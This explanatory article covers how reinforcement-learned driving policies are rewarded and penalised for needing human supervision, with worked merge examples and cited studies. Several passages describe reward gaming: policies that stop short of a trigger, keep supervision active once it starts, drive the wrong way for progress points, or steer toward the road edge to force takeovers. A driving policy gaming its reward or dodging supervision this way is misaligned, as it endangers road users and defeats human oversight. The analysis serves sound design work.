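# Penalising human supervision in reinforcement-learned driving policies: reward design and its effects

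## Driving policies, rewards and the people who supervise automated vehicles

An automated vehicle drives itself for at least part of a trip, with or without a human ready to step in. Its driving policy is the function, now usually a neural network, that turns what the vehicle observes into a driving action such as braking or changing lanes. Engineers can write a policy by hand, train it to copy human drivers, or use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a computer tries out actions, mostly in simulation, and adjusts the policy to increase a numerical score called the reward. The developer decides what counts towards the reward, usually including speed and distance covered. The developer can also subtract points whenever a human has to supervise the vehicle (watch it, ready to control it) or take over (replace the policy's action with their own).

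Reinforcement learning is already used in commercial driving. Tiancheng Lou, chief technology officer of the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai, told investors in the company's *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that it turned to reinforcement learning years ago, because a system that learns only from human driving data cannot become much safer than humans. Lou did not describe the reward in his prepared remarks, so it is unclear from them whether Pony.ai penalises its policy for human help.

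### One car, one merge

A car on a highway on-ramp has to join the next lane before the ramp runs out. At each time step t, the *state* s_t consists of the facts that affect what happens next: the car's speed, the distance left on the ramp, and the positions and speeds of the cars in the lane it must enter. (A real car can only estimate these from its sensors, which cannot detect whether the driver behind means to let it in.) The *action* a_t is how hard the car accelerates or brakes. The policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. After each action, the traffic moves into a new state and the simulator issues a reward r_{t+1}, a single number for that step.

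Training does not chase the next reward alone. Its target is the *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k+1}$$

The *discount factor* γ, normally a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. With one-second steps and γ = 0.99, a reward one minute away keeps about 55% of its weight. With γ = 0.5, a reward ten seconds away keeps about 0.1%. Because traffic differs from one merge to the next, the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return.

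An invented example shows why the choice of γ matters for human supervision. Suppose the car earns 1 point for every second at full speed and loses 2 points for every second in which a human has to supervise. It has two plans for the next ten seconds. In the fast plan it stays at full speed and squeezes into a tight gap, and a human has to supervise during seconds five to eight. In the patient plan it slows down for the first four seconds, earning only 0.4 points a second, lets the other cars go by, and then joins an empty stretch of lane at full speed without supervision. At γ = 0.99 the fast plan returns about 2.0 points and the patient plan about 7.2. At γ = 0.5 the fast plan scores higher, at 1.8 against 0.9, because the supervision penalty comes too late to count for much. The need for a human often arises several seconds after the action that caused it, so a low γ can remove almost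 all of the penalty from the return.

### Who is helping, and who moves the car

"Supervision" is a loose word in this industry, and it covers jobs with very different costs.

A safety driver sits in the vehicle for the whole trip. The policy controls the motion until the safety driver brakes or steers, and then the human takes over. No arrangement costs more in wages, since every vehicle needs its own paid driver. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) cites International Energy Agency figures that the driver can account for more than half of the total cost of a conventional taxi. A robotaxi with a safety driver saves none of that, but companies accept the expense while they test. A former driving instructor who joined Pony.ai as a safety driver in 2021 told Wong that the car might need five or six takeovers a day at the time (*China's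 robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*).

A remote driver also controls the motion, but from an office. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on what automated vehicles should do when they cannot carry on, describes remote-driving stations with a 360-degree camera view, a wheel, pedals and a headset that plays sounds from outside the car. One person can serve several vehicles, but only one at a time. Remote driving also needs a network link that delivers the pictures quickly. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

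In remote assistance, a distant human advises the vehicle, which controls its own motion throughout. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told a senator that its trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), a study of interfaces for this work, notes that giving a command such as "bypass from left" takes far less time than steering the car around the obstacle by hand. Each request therefore takes some seconds of an assistant's attention, plus any time the vehicle spends waiting for the answer.

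The last job is that of the fleet monitor, who watches many vehicles at once and picks out those that will need an operator. *FleetAgent* (2026) proposes a software assistant for this task. Monitors do not control any vehicle's motion. Their wages are spread across the fleet, but the company also has to pay them during quiet hours. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) collects the tasks of a control centre from the literature and divides them between a remote operator and a fleet manager. Companies divide the tasks differently. Zoox wrote to the senator that its remote staff monitor the fleet and give guidance on request, while Waymo insists that its staff do no monitoring and only answer requests.

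These distinctions determine what a reward can penalise. Safety drivers and remote drivers produce takeovers, but remote assistants do not, because the policy's action stands until the vehicle itself changes it. A penalty on takeovers would therefore almost never apply in a fleet that runs on remote assistance, however often its vehicles request advice. The developer would have to penalise requests or minutes of human attention instead.

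### What the operators disclose

Most of the public detail comes from an inquiry by Senator Markey, who wrote in February 2026 to seven companies that run automated vehicles in the United States and later published their answers. The table shows what the companies disclosed about control and staffing.

| Company | Can a remote human move the vehicle? | Remote staff |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, apart from a 2 mph prompt to clear a traffic lane, which it has never used outside training | About 70 on duty, for over 3,000 vehicles |
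| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Two centres, no headcount |
| Zoox | No | Several centres, no headcount |
| Motional | No | One centre, no headcount |
| May Mobility | No | "A relatively small number" |
| Nuro | No | US centres, no headcount |
| Aurora (trucks) | No | Two sites, no headcount |

All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their vehicles need help. The only hard public figure is historical. Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024) note in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* that Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi service, triggered one remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles in San Francisco. Waymo told Markey that its rate of requests per mile has fallen materially and that its vehicles resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, but it withheld the numbers behind both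 statements as trade secrets.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. This ratio does not prove, contrary to the website Human Progress, that the system handles the vast majority of driving situations without human input. Waymo's vehicles drove over four million miles a week, or about 340 miles per hour for each agent on duty. An agent who closed a request every 30 seconds, without a pause, could answer one for every three miles driven. No agent works at that pace, and some of the 70 handle collisions and police calls instead. Still, short answers explain the small staff about as well as rare requests do, and the staffing figure alone does not rule out even a request rate near the lower end of Cruise's.

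The ratio of vehicles to staff also depends on whether it counts all employees or only those on duty. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes roughly 300 employees working forty-hour weeks, which makes about ten vehicles per employee. According to Wong, Goldman Sachs estimates that the industry currently has six vehicles per member of remote staff and will have 26 by 2035. Some of the gap between six and 43 may arise because the first figure counts all employees and the second counts only those on duty.

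The February figures are also out of date. By June Waymo had 3,500 vehicles and more than 500,000 paid trips a week, up from 400,000, according to *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (Axios, 2026). In September it completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone, according to regulator data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule, Human Progress reports. Pony.ai had more than 1,700 vehicles in May 2026. Its remote assistants, like Waymo's, give high-level guidance and never control the car.

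### Why charge a policy for human time

Wages are the clearest reason to limit human supervision. In *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024) built bottom-up cost models of traditional taxi and robotaxi services. According to Salvador's summary, robotaxis cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76% in these models, but labour remained a significant expense. The range depends on assumptions about staffing, and staffing depends on how often the vehicles need human help.

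Delay is a separate financial cost. In the same models, the most important factors in a robotaxi's competitiveness were how many miles it covers and the share of time it spends in productive use. A car that sits waiting for advice does badly on both, and it may also block traffic. Lou told Pony.ai's investors that the public will not accept a car that stops on a fast road to wait for rescue.

A fleet is also easier to expand if its vehicles need less human help. Ten thousand vehicles that each need one minute of help per hour keep about 167 people busy at every moment. If each vehicle needs half as much help, the same people can cover twice the fleet. May Mobility gives its remote assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, so the actual headcount is higher than this calculation gives. A supervision penalty, which the developer subtracts from the reward when a vehicle uses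 human help, includes all of these costs in the one quantity that training tries to increase. Cathy Wu of MIT, who has studied highway merging with Cameron Hickert and Sirui Li, made a related argument in MIT News' *Exploring new methods for increasing safety and reliability of autonomous vehicles* that the best way to make remote supervision reliable is for vehicles to coordinate so that they do not need it.

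A business might penalise human help just to save money, but the penalty also matters for safety because human help tends to cluster where the driving is hard. Safety drivers take the wheel when they judge that the policy is about to do something wrong, and vehicles request help when their software can't resolve a situation with confidence. Developers already use data from these moments. Motional told Markey that plans its remote staff have reviewed can become training data, and that unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now. Motional did not disclose the total number of interactions, so these figures show that one kind of problem shrank relative to the others, but not that the cars need less help overall.

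Requests for help are a noisy signal, however. Waymo's vehicles send them as a precaution even when they could confidently proceed, so a penalty on every request would also penalise harmless caution. Help does not guarantee a good outcome either. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites this case against the industry's assurance that its vehicles ignore dangerous advice. A penalty would have discouraged that request, but it is far from clear that the vehicle would have stopped for the bus if it had not asked for help.

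A deeper problem arises in the merging example if the rule for calling a human misses the fast plan's four risky seconds. The gap is just as tight and the road just as dangerous, but without the penalty for supervision, the plan's return at γ = 0.99 rises from 2.0 to 9.6, above the patient plan's 7.2. Training that works on the score alone will then prefer the fast plan, with its risk unsupervised. This raises the question of whether a policy penalised for needing a human learns to drive in a way that needs less help, or in a way that gets less help than it needs.

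## Defining when human supervision is required

A supervision penalty depends on a supervision trigger, which is the human judgement, formula or trained model used to decide when a vehicle needs supervision. In the merging example, the fast plan scored best just because the trigger missed the plan's risky seconds.

A trigger can raise a false alarm or miss a real need for supervision. A false alarm penalises the policy for help it did not need, and enough false alarms will train it to avoid harmless situations. If the trigger misses a dangerous moment, the policy receives no penalty, so the penalty does not train it to avoid the danger. Developers can leave the decision to a human, calculate it from the positions and speeds of nearby cars, train a model to estimate the risk, or train a second agent to choose when to intervene.

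### Human takeovers

The simplest trigger is a takeover by the driver. A driver who brakes or steers may be reacting to things no engineer thought to include in a formula.

A driver may also take over because they are nervous. Tesla users quoted in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) often took over before the car carried out a manoeuvre, because they felt uncomfortable or did not trust it. One of them, unsure how the car would turn left through a gap in oncoming traffic, was "just not willing to find out". Some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary, since nobody knows whether the car would have crashed.

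A developer can estimate afterwards whether a takeover was needed by replaying the moment in simulation without the human. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that Google/Waymo did this and found that about one in five of its reported manual takeovers would have ended in a collision. The figure is old, and the other takeovers were not all false alarms, because a near miss is also worth preventing. But some manufacturers leave takeovers they consider unnecessary out of their reports, which raises the share of reported takeovers that involved real danger.

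Cases where supervision was needed but nobody intervened are harder to count because they leave no record. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of a dangerous situation that neither the vehicle nor the driver recognises and that, by luck, has no consequences. In such a case, the policy keeps its full reward. These cases can become more common as drivers come to trust the vehicle. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites a prediction from earlier work that test drivers will react more slowly as they grow comfortable with the vehicle. After months of smooth driving, a policy may therefore have fewer takeovers partly because its drivers are watching less closely.

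Simulated training would be much cheaper if a model could predict when a human would take over. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on everyday driving with assistance systems that steer or control speed while the driver stays responsible. The benchmark has 1,793 takeovers from 162 hours of recordings by 150 drivers. The models could use data such as road and cabin video, radar and route information, but nothing recorded from the moment the driver began to act. All of them did little better than guessing from the base rate of takeovers. Wang and colleagues think that the recordings lack the necessary information and that bigger models would not help. The labels show that a driver took over but not why, so some takeovers may have had nothing to do with risk.

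### A rule from physics

Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, used a rule instead of human judgement to determine when supervision is required. An automated vehicle merges from a ramp into a single lane of traffic, and a supervisor takes control if that vehicle and a car on the main road could both reach the merge point within a set time.

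That time, the horizon T, is how long a human needs to take control safely. Hickert, Li and Wu cite a study in which people needed five to eight seconds. The next step is to calculate each car's reachable distance, the farthest it could travel within the horizon:

$$d = vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2$$

Here v is the car's current speed and a is its maximum acceleration. The merge point lies in a car's reachable zone if d is at least the car's distance to that point. Supervision starts when the merge point lies in both cars' reachable zones.

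A car travelling on the main road at 50 mph (22.35 m/s), with an assumed maximum acceleration of 1 m/s², can cover 22.35 × 8 + ½ × 1 × 8² = 178.8 + 32, or about 211 metres, in an eight-second horizon. In a five-second horizon, it can cover 111.75 + 12.5, or about 124 metres.

Suppose this car is 180 metres from the merge point and a car on the ramp is 100 metres from it, travelling at 15 metres per second. In eight seconds the ramp car could cover 152 metres, and both cars could reach the merge point, so supervision under the eight-second rule starts at once. In five seconds the ramp car could cover only 87.5 metres, and neither car could reach the merge point. If both hold their speed, supervision under the five-second rule starts about two and a half seconds later, when the main-road car comes within 124 metres of the merge point.

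In their 2024 study of California highways, Hickert and colleagues chose five seconds. They cite a review of 129 studies in which more than 80% of the average takeover times were below five seconds, and a report that Cruise's remote staff answered 98% of assistance sessions within three seconds. Both figures overstate the case for the shorter horizon, because an average hides the slower people in each study and an operator who has answered a call may not yet understand the traffic. The study also argues that the supervisor has considerably more than five seconds because cars rarely accelerate as hard as the formula assumes. With the numbers above, the extra time is only about 0.6 seconds, since a car at a steady 50 mph takes 5.6 seconds to cover 124 metres.

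### What "conservative" means here

Hickert and colleagues call their rule conservative, meaning that it should err only towards false alarms. The reachable zone includes all the road the car could reach, even if it almost certainly won't. The formula has no speed limit, and a lane change could only shorten the distance a car travels along the road. The rule can also require a supervisor when the two cars would reach the merge point at different times. If the main-road car is 20 metres from the merge point and the ramp car is 140 metres away, the eight-second rule requires a supervisor, although at steady speeds the cars would arrive more than eight seconds apart.

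False alarms become more common as traffic gets heavier. At 50 mph a car takes 9.4 seconds to cover 211 metres. If evenly spaced cars pass the merge point more than about 380 times an hour, at least one is always within that distance, so every merge needs a supervisor. A busy highway lane carries several times as many cars. In a 2024 study, Hickert and colleagues applied the five-second rule to traffic simulated from real counts. With a quarter of vehicles automated and none of them communicating, the rule kept an average of 8.1 supervisors busy in Los Angeles County, compared with 10 if humans supervised every merge. The averages were 7.2 compared with 12 in Orange County, and 5.7 compared with 15 in San Bernardino County, the most sparsely populated of the three.

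Communication reduces unnecessary supervision under this rule. If an automated vehicle on the main road broadcasts its planned path, Hickert and colleagues shrink its reachable zone to the length of the car, plus a safety buffer if needed. This assumes the vehicle follows that path.

The rule is also only as conservative as the acceleration, a, that it assumes. An ordinary car that reaches 60 mph in nine seconds averages about 3 m/s². At that rate the eight-second reach is 275 metres, compared with 211 metres at 1 m/s², so a rule that assumed the lower value could miss a driver who speeds up to close the gap.

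Other dangers fall outside the rule. Hickert, Li and Wu exclude unforeseen events, such as debris on the road, and the 2024 study assumes that the vehicle can handle basics such as keeping its lane. The formula needs correct speeds and distances, which a simulator supplies but real sensors only estimate. If a sensor underestimates a 50 mph car's speed by 10%, the calculated eight-second reach is 18 metres too short. The supervisor can also make mistakes, and the 2021 paper says that "safety", as it uses the term, does not mean an absence of crashes.

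A strength of this trigger is that a policy can affect it only by changing how the cars move. A main-road car that slows from 50 mph to 34 mph cuts its eight-second reach from 211 to 154 metres and gives the merging car more room. But a stopped car has a reach of only 32 metres, so if it stops 40 metres short of the merge point, it no longer sets off the trigger, regardless of the effect on the traffic behind it.

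### Learned estimates of risk

The 2024 study suggests predictive models as an alternative to the reachability rule. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) had already described one such model, a network that learns to predict when a driving model's speed or steering will differ from a human's by more than a set amount, so that it can alert the driver in advance.

Another common approach is to train several copies of a policy and request help when their actions disagree. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) reports both a missed request and an unnecessary one in a driving simulator. When the car in front suddenly turned right, the copies did not disagree enough to trigger a request, although the expert thought the policy needed help. On a curve that the policy was handling well, they disagreed enough to trigger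 one.

Cai, Peng and Zhou's alternative, AIM, learns a score from the expert's corrections. Training pushes the score towards +1 for actions that differ clearly from the expert's and towards −1 for the expert's own. The car requests help when the score is above the 95th percentile of scores for states it has driven through by itself. After 2,000 steps with the expert involved, AIM's policy completed 82% of test drives, against 58% for Thrifty-DAgger, a method that uses uncertainty. The expert was in control for a similar share of training (24% for AIM and 21% for Thrifty-DAgger), so the gain came from better-timed requests.

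These results provide little evidence about human supervisors, because the "experts" were trained networks. The percentile threshold is also awkward for a penalty because it is relative to the policy's own record. If the policy became worse everywhere, the threshold would rise too, and the car might not request help more often.

RAIL uses a fixed threshold instead. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, designed it for cars that may face rare hazards or cyberattacks. It combines three cues, each scaled from 0 to 1: how far the car's actual path departs from the planned one, how soon it could hit something, and how unusual its laser-scanner (LiDAR) readings are. With the published weights, the risk score is

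$$\text{risk} = 1 - (1 - 0.3\,r_{\text{path}})(1 - 0.4\,r_{\text{collision}})(1 - 0.3\,r_{\text{sensor}})$$

and the system reacts when the score exceeds 0.3. Suppose the path and sensor cues are both at 0.1. A collision cue of 0.5 gives a score of 0.25 and no reaction, while a collision cue of 0.8 gives 0.36 and sets off the trigger. Wasif and colleagues say that a single strong anomaly is enough to raise the alarm, but with these weights that is true only of the collision cue. A faked sensor reading can bring the score to 0.3 by itself and no higher.

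In RAIL, software reacts first by choosing a protective adjustment, such as extra braking or a speed cap, and blending it with the policy's action. The human can override at any time. The component that chooses the adjustment is rewarded if no takeover follows, so human help lowers its reward as well.

In ordinary simulated driving this made almost no difference. RAIL averaged 0.75 safety violations per test drive, and HAIM-DRL, an earlier method that learns from a human mentor, averaged 0.76. The difference was much larger when an attack disturbed the steering or acceleration with false commands. Humans took over in 37% of RAIL's drives and 74% of HAIM-DRL's, and the attack caused a crash or road departure in 34% and 65%, respectively. RAIL had fewer failures as well as fewer takeovers, which is consistent with the car needing less help.

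The risk score cannot replace crash counts, though. When Wasif and colleagues removed the collision cue, the average risk score fell from 0.15 to 0.12, while safety violations rose from 0.75 to 1.02 per drive. RAIL's training also rewards the policy for a low score, and a policy could earn that reward in dangerous situations that the cues don't detect.

### A learned intervention agent

Someone still has to choose the threshold for a risk score and the response when it is crossed. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) give both decisions to a second learning agent, called a scheduler. They tested it on a robot arm with five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. At each decision point, the scheduler leaves the policy in control or hands over to one of two software helpers. One steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and the other follows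 a task plan built from standard movements. A human can still step in for safety.

The scheduler learns from its own reward:

$$R = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \gamma^j r_{t+j} - c_{\text{help}} - c_{\text{time}} \min(k/K,\, 1)$$

The sum is the task reward over the k steps that the chosen controller runs. The penalty c_help applies only if the scheduler called a helper, while c_time penalises longer runs and K sets the scale for their length. The trigger therefore includes a penalty for help. If c_help is too high, the scheduler will learn not to call a helper when the policy is failing.

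Lin and colleagues guard against the opposite problem, in which the scheduler relies on the helpers and never detects that the policy has improved. They occasionally force the scheduler to leave the policy in control and measure how far the arm gets. In the ring-transfer task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

Across the five tasks, the trained policies succeeded 89.67% of the time, against 83.67% for the best alternatives. Humans controlled the arm for 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54.03% under HIL-SERL, where an operator makes the corrections. But humans and software helpers together controlled it for 56.04% of steps. A penalty on assistance would therefore have applied to more than half of this system's training steps if it covered the software helpers, but to less than 1% if it covered only human control.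 The 0.77% also excludes any time a human spent watching without touching the controls.

It is far from clear that this would carry over to driving. A car halfway through a merge often can't try again the way a robot arm can open its gripper and retry after missing a ring, so withholding help to see whether the car recovers should be tested in a simulator.

### Choosing a trigger

The human time needed for training limits the choice of trigger early on. Wasif and colleagues ran their simulated cars at ten decisions a second and trained the standard reinforcement learning methods for a million steps, or about 28 hours of driving. With a human trigger, someone would have to watch all 28 hours in each of the five training runs. Methods that learn from human corrections needed only about 30,000 steps in the same comparison, or 50 minutes. The reachability rule needs no human during training,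 only a line of arithmetic per car at each step.

A developer can also combine triggers, for example by training with the reachability rule and then comparing it with takeovers on real roads. If drivers repeatedly take over in situations the rule does not flag, it is probably missing cases that need supervision.

| Trigger | False alarms | Missed needs | Cost in training | How the policy can change the signal | Best suited to |
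|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human takeover | Drivers act on discomfort or distrust | Dangers that nobody notices | A human watches throughout | Smooth driving builds trust and slows reactions | Tests on real roads |
| Reachability rule | Many by design, most of all in dense traffic | Anything except a collision at the merge point | Almost none | By slowing down or stopping | Long simulations of one known manoeuvre |
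| Learned risk estimate | Situations the policy handles well but the model rates as risky | Dangers outside the model's cues or training data | Expert corrections, or cues that engineers tune | By moving into situations the model underrates | Hazards too varied for one formula |
| Learned intervention agent | Help that continues after the policy has improved | More likely if help costs the agent too much | Practice time, software helpers and a human backup | The agent keeps adjusting to the policy, so the standard shifts | Tasks where a failed attempt is cheap |

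## Writing a reward that trades progress against supervision

Once a trigger marks the moments when a vehicle needs supervision, the developer has to decide how much progress each of those moments is worth. The simplest reward subtracts a fixed amount for each one:

$$r_t = p_t - w\,h_t$$

Here p_t is the progress reward at time step t, h_t is 1 while the trigger is active and 0 otherwise, and w is the penalty weight.

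Suppose a car is about to merge. It chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, and its progress reward at each step is its speed divided by its maximum speed, so a second at full speed earns 10 points. If it pushes into the traffic at full speed, a human has to supervise for 30 seconds. If it yields, driving at half speed for 10 seconds, nobody has to supervise. Yielding loses half a point at each of 100 steps, or 50 points in all, and saves 300 steps of supervision. The two plans score the same when 300w = 50, which gives a weight of about 0.17. Above this break-even weight, yielding scores higher. (These sums leave out discounting, which shrinks penalties that come late.)

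The break-even weight depends on how long the supervision lasts. If pushing in needs only 6 seconds of supervision, or 60 steps, the break-even w is 50/60, or about 0.83. With a weight of 0.5, the car would yield to avoid the longer supervision but push in when the supervision is short. That makes sense if the aim is to reduce paid supervision time, but a short period of supervision can be more dangerous than a long one.

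Setting the weight very high can make stopping score better than driving. At w = 0.83, a supervised car loses points whenever it drives below 83% of its full speed, while a stationary car that needs no supervision scores zero. Under the reachability rule that Hickert and colleagues use for merging, a car that stops far enough short of the merge point needs no supervision. In slow traffic that keeps the trigger active, it would then score higher by waiting on the ramp than by joining the queue.

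### Charging for time, for takeovers or for disagreement

Penalising each step of supervision encourages a policy to need help less often and for less time. This suits remote supervision, an idea that Hickert and colleagues borrow from air traffic control, because a supervisor who finishes sooner is free to help another car. However, the penalty also keeps growing when the human is slow to hand back control, a delay the policy did not cause.

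A developer can instead charge only when supervision starts:

$$r_t = p_t - w\,h_t\,(1-h_{t-1})$$

The product h_t(1 − h_{t−1}) equals 1 at the first step of each period of supervision and 0 at every other step. The break-even weight in the example is now 50 per onset, whether the supervision lasts 30 seconds or 6. This form encourages fewer takeovers but not shorter ones. A car that already has a supervisor can keep one for half an hour with no further penalty, and it scores higher by keeping the trigger active than by letting it lapse and start again.

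Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) chose this form in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* because the human drives after the takeover, so what happens next is weak evidence about the policy. They set the penalty at 10 points, the same as for a collision. They offer a proof that the penalty does not change which policy is best, provided that the human always steps in when the next state would be unacceptable. They concede that this condition rarely holds, since people tire and disagree.

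Another gap in the proof is that it relies on potential-based shaping, which adds a penalty when the car enters a bad state and gives the same amount back when the car leaves, so that the two cancel out over a trip. Wu and colleagues' reward never gives the penalty back. In the merging example, a penalty of 60 points per onset changes the best plan from pushing in to yielding. This is not a defect in a supervision penalty, because the developer wants the best policy to change.

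Another option is to grade the charge by how far the policy's action differs from the human's:

$$r_t = p_t - w\,h_t\,(1-h_{t-1})\left(1 - \frac{a_t^{\text{policy}}\cdot a_t^{\text{human}}}{\lVert a_t^{\text{policy}}\rVert\,\lVert a_t^{\text{human}}\rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two actions. If each action is an arrow with a steering part and an acceleration part, the fraction is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite, so the bracket ranges from 0 to 2. Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, apply this penalty at the first step of an intervention, although they train without a progress reward and learn the penalty separately. The penalty encourages the policy to act as the human would, and it is almost zero when the human takes over but does much the same as the policy.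 This removes some false alarms, but a nervous driver who brakes while the policy accelerates still triggers the full penalty.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two actions but ignores their size, so on a straight road, full throttle and light throttle count as the same action. The merging car controls only its acceleration, so the bracket is 2 if one party accelerates and the other brakes, and 0 otherwise. When the bracket is 2, the break-even weight is 25. If the human also accelerates, but more gently than the policy, the bracket is 0 and no weight is high enough to make the car yield. The difference between the two accelerations would work better here.

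Without a penalty for human intervention, a policy can come to depend on the human. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022), which used the cosine penalty before Huang and colleagues did, reports an experiment with the penalty removed. The policy drove straight towards the edge of the road, where the human had to take over, and it kept leaving the road when tested without the human.

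### Ending the drive or setting a budget

A developer can do without a penalty weight by ending the training episode at the takeover. If the takeover comes at step T, the policy collects only the progress it made before then:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} p_t$$

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018) used this scheme on a full-sized car, with each episode running until the safety driver intervened. The scheme encourages the policy to drive as far as it can without a takeover. The safety driver could also undo an episode that ended for a reason other than bad driving, which keeps some false alarms out of the training data.

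The hidden penalty for a takeover is the progress the car would have made in the rest of the episode. This penalty shrinks as the episode runs out, from 600 points with a minute of full-speed driving left to 30 with three seconds left. The merging car scores higher by yielding in both cases, since driving at half speed loses at most half a point per remaining step. The scheme also works only if rewards are positive on average. If the car loses points at every step, for instance because the developer penalises elapsed time, an early takeover raises its score by stopping the losses.

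The remaining form replaces the price of supervision with a limit on its amount:

$$\max_\pi \; J_{\text{progress}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{supervision}}(\pi) \le d$$

J_progress and J_supervision are the expected totals of progress and supervision under the policy π, and d is the budget. The training algorithm enforces the budget with a multiplier λ, which takes the place of w and changes as training goes on:

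$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\bigr)$$

C is the supervision the policy has just used, and η sets how fast the multiplier changes. The penalty for supervision rises when the policy exceeds its budget and falls when it stays within it.

Suppose the budget is 10 seconds of supervision per merge, or 100 steps, and η is 0.0005. The multiplier λ starts at zero, so the car pushes in and uses 300 steps. That is 200 over budget, so λ rises to 0.1. After another such merge, λ reaches 0.2, above the break-even weight of 0.17, and the car yields. It now uses no supervision, so λ drops to 0.15 and the car pushes in again. If the policy adapts at once, λ keeps cycling through 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, and the car pushes in at one merge in three. Supervision then averages exactly 100 steps per merge, which meets the budget, although each merge where the car pushes in still uses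 300.

Real policies adapt slowly, which makes the swings worse. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021), which treats human intervention as a quantity to limit, found the plain update highly unstable and used a PID controller instead. A PID controller reacts to the current excess, the accumulated excess and the trend, while the update above reacts only to the accumulated excess. *Safe Hybrid-Action Reinforcement Learning-Based Decision and Control for Discretionary Lane Change* (2024) and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) use the same method for limits on unsafe driving.

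A budget is easier to set than a weight when a company knows how many supervisors it can afford. But when a policy stays within its budget, λ falls to zero, which removes the incentive to reduce supervision further.

### What counts as progress

All of these forms need a sensible progress reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that much of a trip's value comes only at its end. A single reward on arrival gives a policy little guidance along the way, so developers reward something they can measure at every step. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found rewards for distance covered, speed, staying close to a target speed and even acceleration.

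A car can earn rewards for distance and speed while driving the wrong way. The merging car in the example could turn round and drive back down the ramp at full speed, collecting every progress point without setting off a trigger that covers only the merge point. Measuring the straight-line distance to the destination does not solve the problem, because roads bend. The 2024 review recommends measuring distance along the route instead. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), a study of driving in unfamiliar simulated towns, does this by rewarding movement along a reference path and subtracting points for movement back along it.

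Knox and colleagues considered a version that pays for the share of the route completed at each step:

$$p_t = \frac{L_{t-1} - L_t}{L_0}$$

L_t is the length of route remaining at step t, and L_0 is the length at the start, so a complete trip earns 1. They found a fault in this reward too. They would rather use a service that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before departure than one that always drops its passengers halfway, but both earn the same average score.

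Rewarding route distance also gives a car no reason to hurry. If an episode ends at the destination, the car covers the same distance at any speed, so a car that yields still earns its 50 points, only later. Without discounting, yielding loses no reward, and any positive weight on supervision is enough to make the car yield. It would even wait an hour to save a second of supervision. The break-even weight of 0.17 therefore holds only when the car drives for a fixed length of time. For a fixed route, the developer can add a time penalty. Driving at half speed for ten seconds delays arrival by five seconds, so a penalty of 1 point per step restores the 50-point loss from yielding.

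A penalty for each time step can make waiting worse for the car's total reward than a collision. Suppose a collision loses 100 points and ends the trip, while each step loses 1 point. At ten steps per second, a car stuck behind a broken-down truck loses as much by waiting ten seconds as by driving into the truck. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the same problem in their review. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025) subtracts 50 points for a collision and also for covering less than 3 metres in 500 steps, so a car that waits behind a long blockage eventually receives the same penalty as one that crashes.

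Wu and colleagues' reward for a left turn across traffic is even harsher. At every 0.1-second step, the car loses a point for each metre per second by which its speed differs from 5 m/s. A stationary car therefore loses 10 points in 0.2 seconds, as much as for a collision or a takeover. Their policy still learned to make the turn, but it also trained on the human's actions, so its success does not show that the reward is sound.

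### Eight checks on a reward

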